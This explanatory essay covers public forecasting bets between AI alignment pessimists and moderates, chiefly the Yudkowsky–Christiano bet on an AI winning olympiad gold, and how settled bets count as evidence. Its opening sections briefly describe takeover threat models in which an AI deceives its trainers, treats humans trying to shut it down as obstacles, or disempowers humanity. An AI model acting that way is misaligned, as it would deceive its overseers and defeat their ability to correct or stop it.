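# Public bets between pessimists and moderates about AI alignment

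## The two camps and what a bet can measure

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. People who work on it disagree widely about how hard it is. Pessimists think alignment will very probably fail on the present course, and the best known of them expect the failure to kill everyone. Moderates also take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously but think humanity has a substantial chance of avoiding one. Since 2021, people on both sides have tried to turn this disagreement into bets and recorded forecasts. In the most famous case, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimist, and Paul Christiano, a moderate, gave different probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky won.

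### What pessimists and moderates expect

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Nate Soares, another prominent pessimist, also works. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, described Yudkowsky in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) as known for his pessimism about averting AI catastrophe. According to a MIRI summary, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2021 because he thought the field had made almost no progress and he had no research ideas that seemed likely to change that.

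One of his arguments starts from the claim that somebody will have to take a drastic step, which he calls a pivotal act, to stop any later AI from destroying the world. Every pivotal act that looks workable to him needs an AI that searches through possible courses of events and picks the ones that score highest. Such an AI is good at getting round obstacles, and a human who tries to shut it down or redirect it is an obstacle. Soares compared the plans of such a system to a laser that must hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors. The machinery has to refocus and redirect the beam whenever something disturbs it, yet the engineers also want it not to correct disturbances they cause themselves, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

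Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, considers AI takeover a serious risk. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists as its first agreement that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. In 2023 he gave an AI takeover a probability of 22%, and told readers to treat such figures as having half a significant digit. But he rejects the pessimists' confidence. He thought it unclear, for instance, whether AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers, or whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones. Richard Ngo, who argued against Yudkowsky in the same period, expected fairly narrow systems to outdo people at many kinds of scientific research, and had some hope of training them with human feedback on bounded tasks.

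Much of the argument between the camps concerns speed. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability too fast for society to adapt. The opposite is a gradual takeoff. Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In MIRI's summary of the two positions, Christiano held that the essential technology already existed in 2021, in systems such as the language model GPT-3, and that more computing power would steadily raise its impact over decades. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build a general AI, and that once somebody did, it would very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. He expected economic growth to look ordinary until then.

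Takeoff speed matters for alignment because a gradual takeoff gives people weaker systems to learn from, and perhaps to use for alignment research, before a mistake is fatal. Capabilities are also much easier to forecast than alignment, so most of the bets are about capabilities. The two camps don't divide cleanly on takeoff speed. In early 2022, even Christiano put the probability of a hard takeoff at 30%. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, citing a private conversation, reported that Christiano now sees only a 40% chance of a takeoff that is gradual by his own definition.

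The push to put forecasts on record came out of chatroom debates that MIRI held from September 2021 and published almost unedited. Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought that recent events supported his view. Yudkowsky argued that sudden advances had surprised people who reasoned like Christiano, and cited AlphaGo (which beat the best human Go players), GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 (which predicts the shapes of proteins). Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they predicted anything about 2015 to 2020, had been much more wrong than right. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who means to claim later that events surprised his opponents has to state his own expectations in advance. Yudkowsky also wanted a record, so that if he was right he would have the credibility while there was still a year or two left to use it. But he was less eager than Christiano, and worried that they were trying to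 make formal bets before they had found out where they disagreed.

### How a settled bet counts as evidence

Suppose Ana gives an event a probability p of 60% and Ben gives it a probability q of 20%. If the event happens, the strength of the evidence for Ana's view over Ben's is the likelihood ratio p/q. Here it is 60/20, or 3, meaning the event was three times as probable on Ana's view as on Ben's. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is 40/80, or one half, and favours Ben by two to one.

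We can express the same ratios in bits by taking their base-2 logarithm, so that one bit is a doubling. Ana gains log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, if the event happens, and Ben gains 1 bit if it does not. Bits are convenient because they add where ratios multiply, so three independent bets that each give the same person one bit total three bits, or eight to one. Bets that depend on the same underlying development are not independent, and adding their bits would count the same evidence more than once.

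An observer multiplies her initial relative trust in Ana and Ben by the ratio. If she trusted them equally, a win for Ana moves her to three to one in Ana's favor, and a win for Ben moves her to two to one in Ben's favor. If she started at nine to one in Ben's favor, a win for Ana still leaves her at three to one in Ben's favor. So two observers can agree on a bet's outcome and its strength as evidence, and still disagree about whom to believe.

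Both parties can reasonably want such a bet. Ana estimates that she has a 60% chance of gaining 1.58 bits and a 40% chance of losing 1, so she expects to gain about 0.55 bits. Ben expects to gain about 0.48 bits, based on his own estimates.

When both people think an event is improbable, the two sides of a bet on it are worth very different amounts. Suppose one forecaster says 2% and the other says 1%. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 2% gains one bit. If it doesn't, the one who said 1% gains about 0.015 bits, and would need about 68 independent non-events of the same kind to make up for a single loss. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, did this calculation for the olympiad bet, in which he said 8% and Yudkowsky said 16%. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if none did.

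All of this compares one forecaster with another. If the event was almost certain, Ana beats Ben by a wide margin even though her own forecast was much too low.

### Probability, skill and theory

A settled bet can provide evidence about the probability someone stated, that person's general skill as a forecaster, or the theory behind the forecast. It directly tests only the stated probability, and even there a single outcome proves little. If Ben's 20% were exactly right, Ana would still win one time in five.

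Judging a forecaster's skill takes a long record. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, about twenty should happen, and it takes around a hundred forecasts to begin to tell judgement from luck. The record also has to be on relevant questions, since someone who forecasts elections well may have no special insight into machine learning.

The theory is the hardest part to test with a bet, because a theory about how AI will develop rarely fixes a probability for a given contest in a given year. The forecaster has to fill the gap with guesses about who will try, how much money they will spend and how hard the task is for machines. To see how much of the forecast comes from the theory, we can ask what probability the same person would give if she dropped the theory but kept all the guesses. Suppose Ana would then say 55% instead of 60%. The event then favors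 her theory by a likelihood ratio of 60/55, which is about an eighth of a bit. The other 1.46 bits of her win over Ben come from her better guesses about everything else.

Christiano called his olympiad forecast mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. In a reply to a reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he added that the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to decide whose model was right. A commenter there took Yudkowsky's side of the bet but said his own reasons were probably different. Both of them won, so an observer can't tell from the result whose reasons were better.

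Bets are also less informative when rival theories make similar predictions about the near future. In September 2021, Yudkowsky observed that he and Christiano each felt their own view fitted the present world very well, and that both would consult the same trend lines if asked about the next year. Their theories differed mainly in what they implied about the last stretch before transformative AI (AI that changes the world economy on the scale of the industrial revolution). If two theories give an event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a dramatic outcome provides zero bits of evidence about which is right.

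Unlike a theory that makes narrow predictions, one that spreads its probability thinly over many futures is rarely refuted by events. But it also gains little support when any one of those futures occurs, because it gave that one little weight. Yudkowsky was in roughly this position because he insisted that the future is hard to predict.

### Rules and stakes

A bet's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding who has won. They have to specify the event, the deadline, the evidence that counts and how to settle borderline cases. Without them, each party can interpret a messy outcome as the result they expected. But the criteria may end up testing something other than what the parties were arguing about.

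One of Christiano's side forecasts shows how easily this happens. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but he wrote a mechanical rule to avoid disputes. The rule selected problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or was algebra in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it selected problem 3. A commenter objected that problems hard for people can be easy for machines, and that problem 3 of the 2005 olympiad, an inequality, has a one-line proof for a program with the right built-in technique. Christiano conceded the point. He estimated perhaps a 10% chance that the rule would select an inequality of this type in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give a 5% chance from this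 loophole alone, which is more than the 4% he had given for the whole forecast.

What the parties stake also affects how much others can learn from the result. If they bet money, they have to agree on a price. Say Ana pays Ben $40 for a promise of $100 if the event happens. She thinks the promise is worth $60 and he thinks it is worth $20, so both accept. But the contract shows only that Ana's probability was above 40% and Ben's was below it. Someone who believed 41% could have made the same purchase, so an observer who sees only the payment cannot work out the likelihood ratio. Betting money discourages idle talk, but it also makes long bets less attractive to the buyer. $40 invested at 5% a year grows to nearly $49 in four years, so a person who gives the event a 45% chance has no financial reason to buy a promise that takes that long to settle.

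A prediction market lets many traders buy and sell contracts of this sort, and people read the price as a probability. Some markets use play money, which lets anyone take part but means that traders lose no real money when they are wrong. On Manifold, a play-money site, a user opened a market on the olympiad question, and one trader said he had pushed the price from 58% down to 40% by himself. He thought the bet was a bargain but complained that his balance would be tied up for years. Someone speaking for the site agreed that this was a general problem with long-term questions and suggested several remedies, including small interest-free loans and a fee on idle balances.

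Play money can imitate bits of credit. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* imagined Christiano and Yudkowsky each starting with 1,000 units, with Christiano staking 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If Yudkowsky won, he would lead by 1,333 to 667, or two to one, and if Christiano won, he would lead by 1,037 to 963.

Christiano and Yudkowsky chose to bet reputation, which requires no money up front, but there is no fixed rule for how much reputation a win should earn. Christiano first wrote that if two people started out giving both men equal weight, a win for Yudkowsky should leave him with twice Christiano's weight. One reader thought that was far too strong, given how little effort either man had spent on the question, and proposed 1.05 times instead. Christiano moved his sentence to a footnote and said that, since neither of them had thought about the question carefully, it would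 be reasonable not to update much either way.

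## The bets Yudkowsky and Christiano proposed and did not make

The olympiad bet was one of more than a dozen ideas that Yudkowsky, Christiano and the people around them proposed, almost none of which led to a bet. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) began looking for bets in September 2021, in a chat that MIRI published that November, and kept looking in the comments below it. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology and to let Yudkowsky pick it. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts proved about as good as his own where they differed.

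### Growth in the world economy

Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff contains a forecast. He expected the world economy to double in four years, growing by about 19% a year, before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky was confident this would not happen, largely because he thought regulation would keep AI out of most of the economy. He argued that even a perfect translation program would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. Neither man put odds on the doubling in these exchanges.

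Christiano suggested an easier threshold, a single year of 10% growth in world output before doom, and called it very likely. He gave the usual rate as 3 to 4% a year. Yudkowsky thought 10% would be hard to reach and wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but he said his model didn't rule out such growth. If AI clearly caused it, he would concede only that events looked more like Christiano's story than his own. Another problem, in Christiano's view, was that Yudkowsky couldn't win until the world ended.

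In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, in February 2022, Christiano came back with a 25% chance that there would be four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above 10% in each. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and agree that automation was the cause. Four years at just over 10% would raise output by about 46%, well short of a doubling. Yudkowsky would win early if the end of the world came to seem too close for four years of fast growth to happen first, for instance if the economy grew 50% in one year after a year below 10%. Christiano found these terms unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Dropping the deadline would have raised Christiano's probability, but it would also have made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. Yudkowsky did not reply with a figure of his own, and the two made no bet.

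### Programmers' pay and the cost of training

Later in September 2021, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, tried again. Yudkowsky said he would count it as a victory for Christiano if ordinary, fairly good programmers earned $20 million a year, or if somebody spent $10 trillion to train a single model. Even $50 billion on one model would seem to him a little more like the world Christiano expected. He admitted that none of these events gave him a way to win.

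By February 2022 Yudkowsky had lowered the salary to $10 million. He thought that salary, the $10 trillion model and the four-year doubling were all more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, and he offered to concede points if they happened. But Christiano didn't expect two of the three. He doubted that many programmers would ever be paid more than $10 million, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until humanity had already faced the risk from misaligned AI.

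Christiano thought they might bet on something less decisive, such as whether training runs would cost $1 billion, which he assumed he thought much more likely than Yudkowsky did. He didn't expect the result to refute either of them, because in his experience events weaken a worldview slightly and rarely falsify it. Neither man named a probability or a date, so there is no way to measure how much credit Christiano would deserve for a $1 billion training run, however soon it happened.

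A $10 trillion model would cost nearly fourteen times the combined capital spending that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan for 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put that spending at 77% above the year before. A $50 billion model would take about 7% of it, so the companies could afford one, but the total covers data centres with many uses and doesn't show what anybody spent on a single model.

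That total matters more for a forecast Christiano made in passing. In September 2021 he estimated research and development spending at roughly $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for hardware. He expected it to reach something like trillions before the end, with investors paying largely in the hope of future profits. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model and asked for something earlier to bet on. Investment has since moved a long way in the direction that Christiano predicted and Yudkowsky thought bureaucracy would block, though the four companies' total is still short of a trillion and measures capital spending, not research spending. Yudkowsky would probably have done worse on this bet than on any of the others they didn't make.

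### Code, chips and translation

Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, was new in 2021, and Christiano thought it was not yet useful. He guessed that its income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually, leaving it below $320 million after five doublings. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He added that he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. Christiano wanted to bet on a threshold instead, because a big jump in value would surprise him, while a commercial failure would surprise him no more than it would surprise Yudkowsky.

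They then considered a bet on whether the income would rise smoothly or in jumps, but could not say how to measure jumpiness. Yudkowsky also worried that competition might hold down the sellers' earnings even as the tool became far more valuable to its users. If income had grown smoothly but tenfold each year, Christiano would have been right about the smoothness but badly wrong about the speed, and they never decided which of the two the bet was about.

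Christiano predicted that the chip company Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, because he believed it was selling its graphics processors at ten times cost and could not keep that up. He had already bet his own money on this view and lost, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% over the previous year and Nvidia rose 70%. He liked the bet even more for the next year, and offered to bet that the chip manufacturer TSMC would outperform Nvidia. Yudkowsky objected that two share prices are noisy and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would ruin TSMC for reasons unrelated to AI. He had no forecast of his own, but said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market.

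*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026) reported that $89 billion of Nvidia's revenue that quarter came from data centres. Revenue does not measure Nvidia's markup, and Christiano had not said when the markup would fall, but customers plainly had not moved away from Nvidia by then. This counts somewhat against Christiano as a forecaster of the chip industry, but not in favour of Yudkowsky, who made no prediction.

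In the comments, Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its growth would be closer to doubling than to tenfold. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in the use of translation were possible, but he was unsure that anyone could charge much for it. He expected romantic chatbots to earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars could drive anywhere, then added that the chatbots might already earn that much in China. Christiano asked for more precise questions, such as when services like Waymo's robotaxis would reach a given revenue. Yudkowsky thought they were still only sketching views of the future that someone could compare in five years.

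Such a bet may not have tested much anyway. Christiano said he would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year developing a product and its profits then jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year. But he did not find it credible that $1 billion of spending would lead to $100 billion a year in revenue, or that $100 million of spending would lead to control of the world.

Yudkowsky had tentatively guessed that AI would kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars. Another commenter proposed a bet that at least a month would pass between the first fully autonomous car on the road and the end of the world. Yudkowsky wasn't interested, replying that his model implied very little about how much time would remain once people could buy such a car.

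### The Riemann Hypothesis and big jumps from single ideas

The most informative proposal was about a machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about where a particular function equals zero. Yudkowsky suggested that such a proof, if it came before AI had visibly accelerated the world economy, would fit the future he expected better than the one Christiano expected. Christiano gave a probability of one third that a machine proof would come before sustained economic growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%.

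At 90%, a proof coming first would have favoured Yudkowsky by 2.7 to 1, or about 1.4 bits, while growth coming first would have favoured Christiano by about 2.7 bits. Each stood to gain more than he did from the olympiad bet, so this would have been a much better test.

But Yudkowsky would not say 90%. He was mostly confident that the growth would never happen, and far less sure of the proof. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% if the end was about five years away and perhaps 65% if it was further off. That left a large chance that the world would end with neither the proof nor the growth, in which case nobody would collect. He also feared that growth might reach 7% without much help from AI, and wanted an independent estimate of when that could happen before he would bet even at 80%. He asked whether Christiano would at least agree, without any odds, that an early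 proof sounded more like Yudkowsky's world. On 24 September Christiano answered that an early proof wouldn't surprise him much, because he expected 7% growth to come fairly close to the end, with plenty of time for a proof before it. They moved on, though one third and 80% were still far apart.

Neither event has happened yet. The closest result is in a batch of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. The Next Web (October 2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported that the manuscripts include a result on regions where the function has no zeros. The hypothesis is about where the zeros are, but this result does not prove it.

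They then discussed the size of technical jumps. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if one clever idea did more good than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky thought he would be extremely likely to win such a bet, and asked about the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano looked up the original paper, which showed a gain of roughly a hundredfold on translation from English to German and tenfold from English to French. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view, but he kept his forecast because he expected such gains to shrink as more people and money entered a field. He said it would be a "significant strike" against him if the AI lab DeepMind beat Google Brain, another Google lab, on translation the next year with a tenth of the computing.

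Yudkowsky then asked whether it would count if DeepMind released a translator in 2023 that was nearly as good as a person, with a published graph showing that it matched the previous best system with a twelfth of the training. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's own translator would be by then, and whether the market for the new one would be large compared with the cost of developing it. Both doubted that labs would publish clean comparisons for expensive models. Yudkowsky's theory also suggested a slightly different test, since he expected old methods to stop improving no matter how much computing power they were given.

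They stopped for the day without naming any odds. I think this was the biggest missed opportunity of the series, because Christiano thought the question that mattered for forecasting the end was how much progress comes from unpredictable ideas rather than scaling up, and he could not say the same about the olympiad.

### Why the proposals failed

When a commenter suggested that Yudkowsky bet on an event he thought more likely than not, Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find one that he put at 75% within five years and Christiano put at 25%. He gave few non-obvious events a probability as high as 75%. A bet on an event they put at 75% and 25% would have provided about 1.6 bits of evidence in favor of whoever was right.

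Christiano proposed dealing with low probabilities by making many bets at once. Suppose he gives each of eight independent events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none happens, observers should double Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's. If exactly one happens, they should increase Yudkowsky's relative weight by a factor of about one and a half. Christiano and Yudkowsky never found eight such questions to bet on.

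Cotra proposed that Yudkowsky and Christiano take a basket of performance measures and bet on how many would rise above trend within two or three years, and she offered to find someone to compile the list. Yudkowsky expected that to fail too, because he and Christiano would extrapolate the same trends. He also expected measurable trends to continue for a while, partly because researchers tune their systems to whatever people measure. He would have preferred to bet on how intelligent the systems seemed to people, but that was much harder to score.

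Revenue was the other obvious measure to bet on, and the only general way they had of deciding whether an advance was a big deal, but Yudkowsky's views on regulation ruled it out. Christiano said his main update from the first conversation was that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to appear from nowhere with a hugely profitable model, even though somebody might do so with one that could end the world.

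Christiano also wanted to give Yudkowsky a chance to make very surprising predictions, so they searched for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. According to a footnote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they found no clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days".

### Whether the pessimistic view makes near-term predictions

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy events only at the end, so he couldn't tell what it ruled out before then. He was willing to accept that they might disagree only about the end. But if so, he said, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that his worldview had been making great predictions, or say in five years that the world looked the way he had predicted. Christiano thought the beliefs behind his own view of advanced AI also applied to everyday questions about technology, and he expected to forecast the answers better than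 Yudkowsky would. If Yudkowsky's view didn't apply to those questions, Christiano considered that an important difference between their views.

Yudkowsky answered that his confident claims were about AI well beyond the human level. He compared the period before that to a rocket's passage through a turbulent atmosphere, and repeated that the future is notoriously hard to predict. If Christiano thought the near future was more predictable, Yudkowsky said, he could publish his forecasts for the next five years. Yudkowsky would object where he disagreed, and Christiano would earn credit for the rest if they came true.

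Christiano didn't think a list of only his own predictions would help much. They all felt boring to him, and if 2 out of 20 unlikely events happened, nobody could tell whose view to trust without Yudkowsky's probabilities for the same events. He wanted Yudkowsky to give a 20% chance to several events that Christiano gave only 5%. If five such events were independent and none happened, Christiano would score about 1.2 bits better than Yudkowsky.

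Yudkowsky did give a number when someone showed him a specific forecast he disagreed with. A commenter reported that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI winning the olympiad challenge by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky immediately doubled it. He thought this was a little progress even if Christiano agreed with him. Christiano's estimate was lower than the Metaculus figure, and this disagreement became their bet.

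The same comments include an argument about what forecasts need to predict. GPT-3 had roughly continued a trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text, but one commenter complained that nobody had used the trend to forecast the new abilities GPT-3 also gained. Yudkowsky said that people who expect gradual progress can predict the test scores and still miss the sudden changes that matter. Christiano invited him to propose another measure but doubted that Yudkowsky could. Another commenter told Yudkowsky that he had just made a testable claim and should name a sudden change to bet on. Yudkowsky replied by pointing to the discussion of theorem proving.

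Christiano's complaint is fair against anyone who claims a successful forecasting record without having written the forecasts down. Yudkowsky held him to the same standard, saying it wasn't enough for Christiano to report afterwards that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him. But the complaint doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong about how things will end, and Christiano's view was also hard to test for a while. He expected sudden gains to disappear from a field once the stakes were large enough to attract heavy investment, and in 2021 he didn't think any deep learning lab was close to paying for itself. Yudkowsky called this a shame, since he thought the world could end before most of the labs did.

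## The terms of the Mathematical Olympiad bet

The olympiad bet grew out of a question about theorem proving, the branch of AI that tries to produce mathematical proofs. In November 2021, in the comments below the chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky said he might be the more optimistic of the two about it. He meant that it might soon produce amazing demonstrations, not that it would become useful or profitable. He asked Christiano what he expected it to be unable to do within five years.

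Christiano said he would forecast by drawing roughly straight lines through results like those of GPT-f, an early theorem prover built on a language model. He thought an AI was "significantly more than 5 years away" from olympiad gold. He guessed that after five years automated provers would solve about 10% of the problems on the olympiad's shortlist, not counting geometry and three-variable inequalities, which are easier for machines. He said he had hardly thought about this number.

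Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving lacked one trick, as computer Go had before neural networks could guide a search through possible moves. He said he wouldn't be surprised at all if theorem proving made shocking headlines in 2023 and an AI won gold at the Olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, then at 2% after a little more thought. He gave less than 4% for gold by the end of 2025.

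A commenter then cited the Metaculus forecast of about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled it to "at least 16%", saying he would have to look into the subject before he could say how much more. Hearing Christiano's 1% had probably moved him somewhat towards it, but he kept his figure because he thought they should compare the estimates they had reached independently.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could rule out an advance four years ahead. He argued that sceptics who say something won't happen in the next five years are right in most years, but keep saying it until about two years before it happens. He asked how much warning Christiano expected to get. Christiano said he had no fixed horizon. He would become less confident in ruling out a gold as results got closer to that level, and perhaps much more confident if spending rose from $1 million to $1 billion and results still weren't close.

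### From 4% to 8%

Christiano had competed at the olympiad in 2008 and was relying on his memory of it. Ajeya Cotra suggested that he say which medal he meant, and he specified gold. Then he looked at the olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive automated prover would do. He thought it would probably miss gold in four of the ten years, had a difficult but possible path to it in another four, and could plausibly win it in 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold. A lab could also try again every year until it met an easy paper. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem.

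Three years later, before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained his first figures in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard the tasks in his own field are. He added that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most, which made Christiano more likely to be wrong about it. Christiano had corrected himself within the same week, without seeing any progress in AI, so he didn't count the correction as a lesson about forecasting AI. He suspected that a wish to be consistent had kept his final number too low. But he said gold now looked close mainly because public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

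Yudkowsky's forecast was 16%, so correcting the opposing forecast from 4% to 8% halved his gain from a gold medal, from two bits to one.

After OpenAI announced in February 2022 that a system had solved some formal olympiad problems, Christiano wrote up the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The post records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than a 16% chance, that an AI built before the contest could win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano offered Yudkowsky a few more weeks to revise his forecast.

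Both men thought gold was unlikely. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% (about five to one against) and Christiano at 8% (eleven or twelve to one against). Christiano was uneasy that his position was the more unusual one. He believed most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, though he guessed that most AI academics would side with him. He would have preferred a bet in which his own probability was closer to 50% and Yudkowsky held the contrarian view.

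Neither man staked any money. But in early 2023 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2026, and posted about it under the title *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

### The borrowed rules

The bet took its conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public proposal to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the olympiad. Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, one of the challenge's founders, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that olympiad problems were the hardest class of problems that smart people can learn to solve fairly reliably.

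Under the proposed rules, the AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and would have to produce a proof that Lean could check in ten minutes or less. Like a human contestant, it would have 4.5 hours for each set of three problems. It could use unlimited computing power but could not access the internet. It would get no partial credit. Its makers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

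Yudkowsky immediately rejected the open-source condition because a lab might have the capability and not publish it. Christiano didn't care about the condition, so they dropped it. The Metaculus figure they started from may have reflected the condition, since Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) includes it. One commenter guessed that most forecasters had overlooked it. If they had taken it into account, 8% was too low an estimate for the capability alone, and Yudkowsky's doubling partly corrected for that.

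The Grand Challenge also provided little basis for settling disputes. Its page described the rules as a preliminary proposal, and nobody developed them much further. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called the challenge an inactive idea from many years ago, and said Selsam had lost interest after deciding that proofs in ordinary language were the way forward. A participant in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) recalled that the organisers had never officially set formal rules. Christiano therefore had to write most of the detailed conditions himself.

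### Gold and the hardest problem

Christiano was most confident that machines would fail on the hardest olympiad problems, especially ad hoc ones that no standard method solves. Among people, solving those problems correlates closely with winning gold, but he realised this might not hold for machines, so he made a separate forecast about the hardest problem. His mechanical rule for choosing between problems 3 and 6 favoured combinatorics, where he thought ordinary automation would struggle, over geometry, where he thought it could achieve a lot.

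Each olympiad problem is worth seven points. An AI that gets no partial credit scores 28 by solving four problems or 35 by solving five, so four are enough for gold only in years when the cutoff is 28 or lower. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and Christiano expected a good program to solve many geometry problems and several standard types of equation and inequality. He said most of his 8% estimate came from the chance that one of the four annual exams would suit machines.

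A commenter who had won a silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought 8% and 4% were too close together. He explained that the olympiad jury doesn't worry about brute-force solutions that would take a good contestant more than a few hours, but a dedicated program can carry them out easily. Such a program could score 14 points on a paper with two geometry problems. He put the chance that an AI could solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024 at over 50%. It would then need only one medium problem in algebra or number theory, or both if the contestants found the paper easy. He said a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper even if it could not solve problem 6.

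Christiano found this plausible. He agreed that the hardest problem was considerably harder than gold, and suspected that the commenter also put a much higher probability on gold than he did. But the commenter who had found the loophole in the mechanical rule thought gold was harder, and would have bet on the "hardest problem" ahead of it. Someone else asked whether solving all six problems would be a better test than either. Christiano had suggested a side bet on this in November, giving only a 20% chance that an AI that won gold would solve all six. He expected Yudkowsky to give a higher probability, since Yudkowsky might expect AI to jump straight past the human level. The side bet never became part of the final terms.

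So the main bet did not test Christiano's firmest belief very well. In an easy year, an AI could have won gold with four or five fairly mechanical solutions, which Christiano considered possible after looking at past papers. Yudkowsky would still have earned his full bit. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* similarly argued before the 2025 contest that the olympiad might show whether AI systems had become more creative, but that the colour of the medal would not.

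### What a win was worth

Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano 0.13 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 92/84) if none did. By their own estimates, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only about 0.05 bits and Christiano about 0.04. Both thought the most likely outcome was a small win for Christiano.

This calculation needs an exact forecast from Yudkowsky, who had said only "at least 16%". If he really believed 30%, he should have lost 0.39 bits when there was no gold medal, three times as much as at 16%. Christiano thought Yudkowsky would probably want more than a factor of two in credit for a gold medal, and asked him to state a higher probability in advance so that he would also lose more if it didn't happen. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky, and then said he would treat the forecast as exactly 16%.

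Christiano's first suggestion, that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, came from a standard way of combining forecasts. An observer averages the experts' probabilities, weighted by how much she trusts each expert, and then updates the weights by the likelihood ratio. If she started with equal weights, she would give gold a 12% chance. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky would have two thirds of the weight. If the period ended without one, Christiano would have about 52%.

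The commenter who had proposed a factor of 1.05 instead of doubling wanted only 1.005 for a Christiano win. A factor of 1.05 would move Yudkowsky from half of the weight to just over 51%. The commenter also wanted the update to depend on more details, and would have given Yudkowsky more credit for a gold medal in 2022 than for one in 2025.

The two factors apply to different questions. Doubling is right if the observer wants to know which of the two numbers was better. But she may want to know who is the better forecaster of AI in general, and the better forecaster can easily have the worse number on one hastily considered question. Suppose she thinks the better forecaster would have the better number on this question only 54% of the time. Then the probability of gold is 12.3% if Yudkowsky is the better forecaster and 11.7% if Christiano is, a ratio of about 1.05.

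Christiano largely accepted the objection. He still endorsed the doubling rule in general, but said observers might update less, partly because their other evidence about the two men was not independent of this bet. He moved the doubling to a footnote but kept the stake of one bit in the main text.

### The updates Christiano announced in advance

Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, because powerful AI would then be possible sooner, at least technologically. He might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would take gold as significant evidence that social facts and engineering effort, rather than the slow and smooth scaling of machine learning, limit the speed of takeoff.

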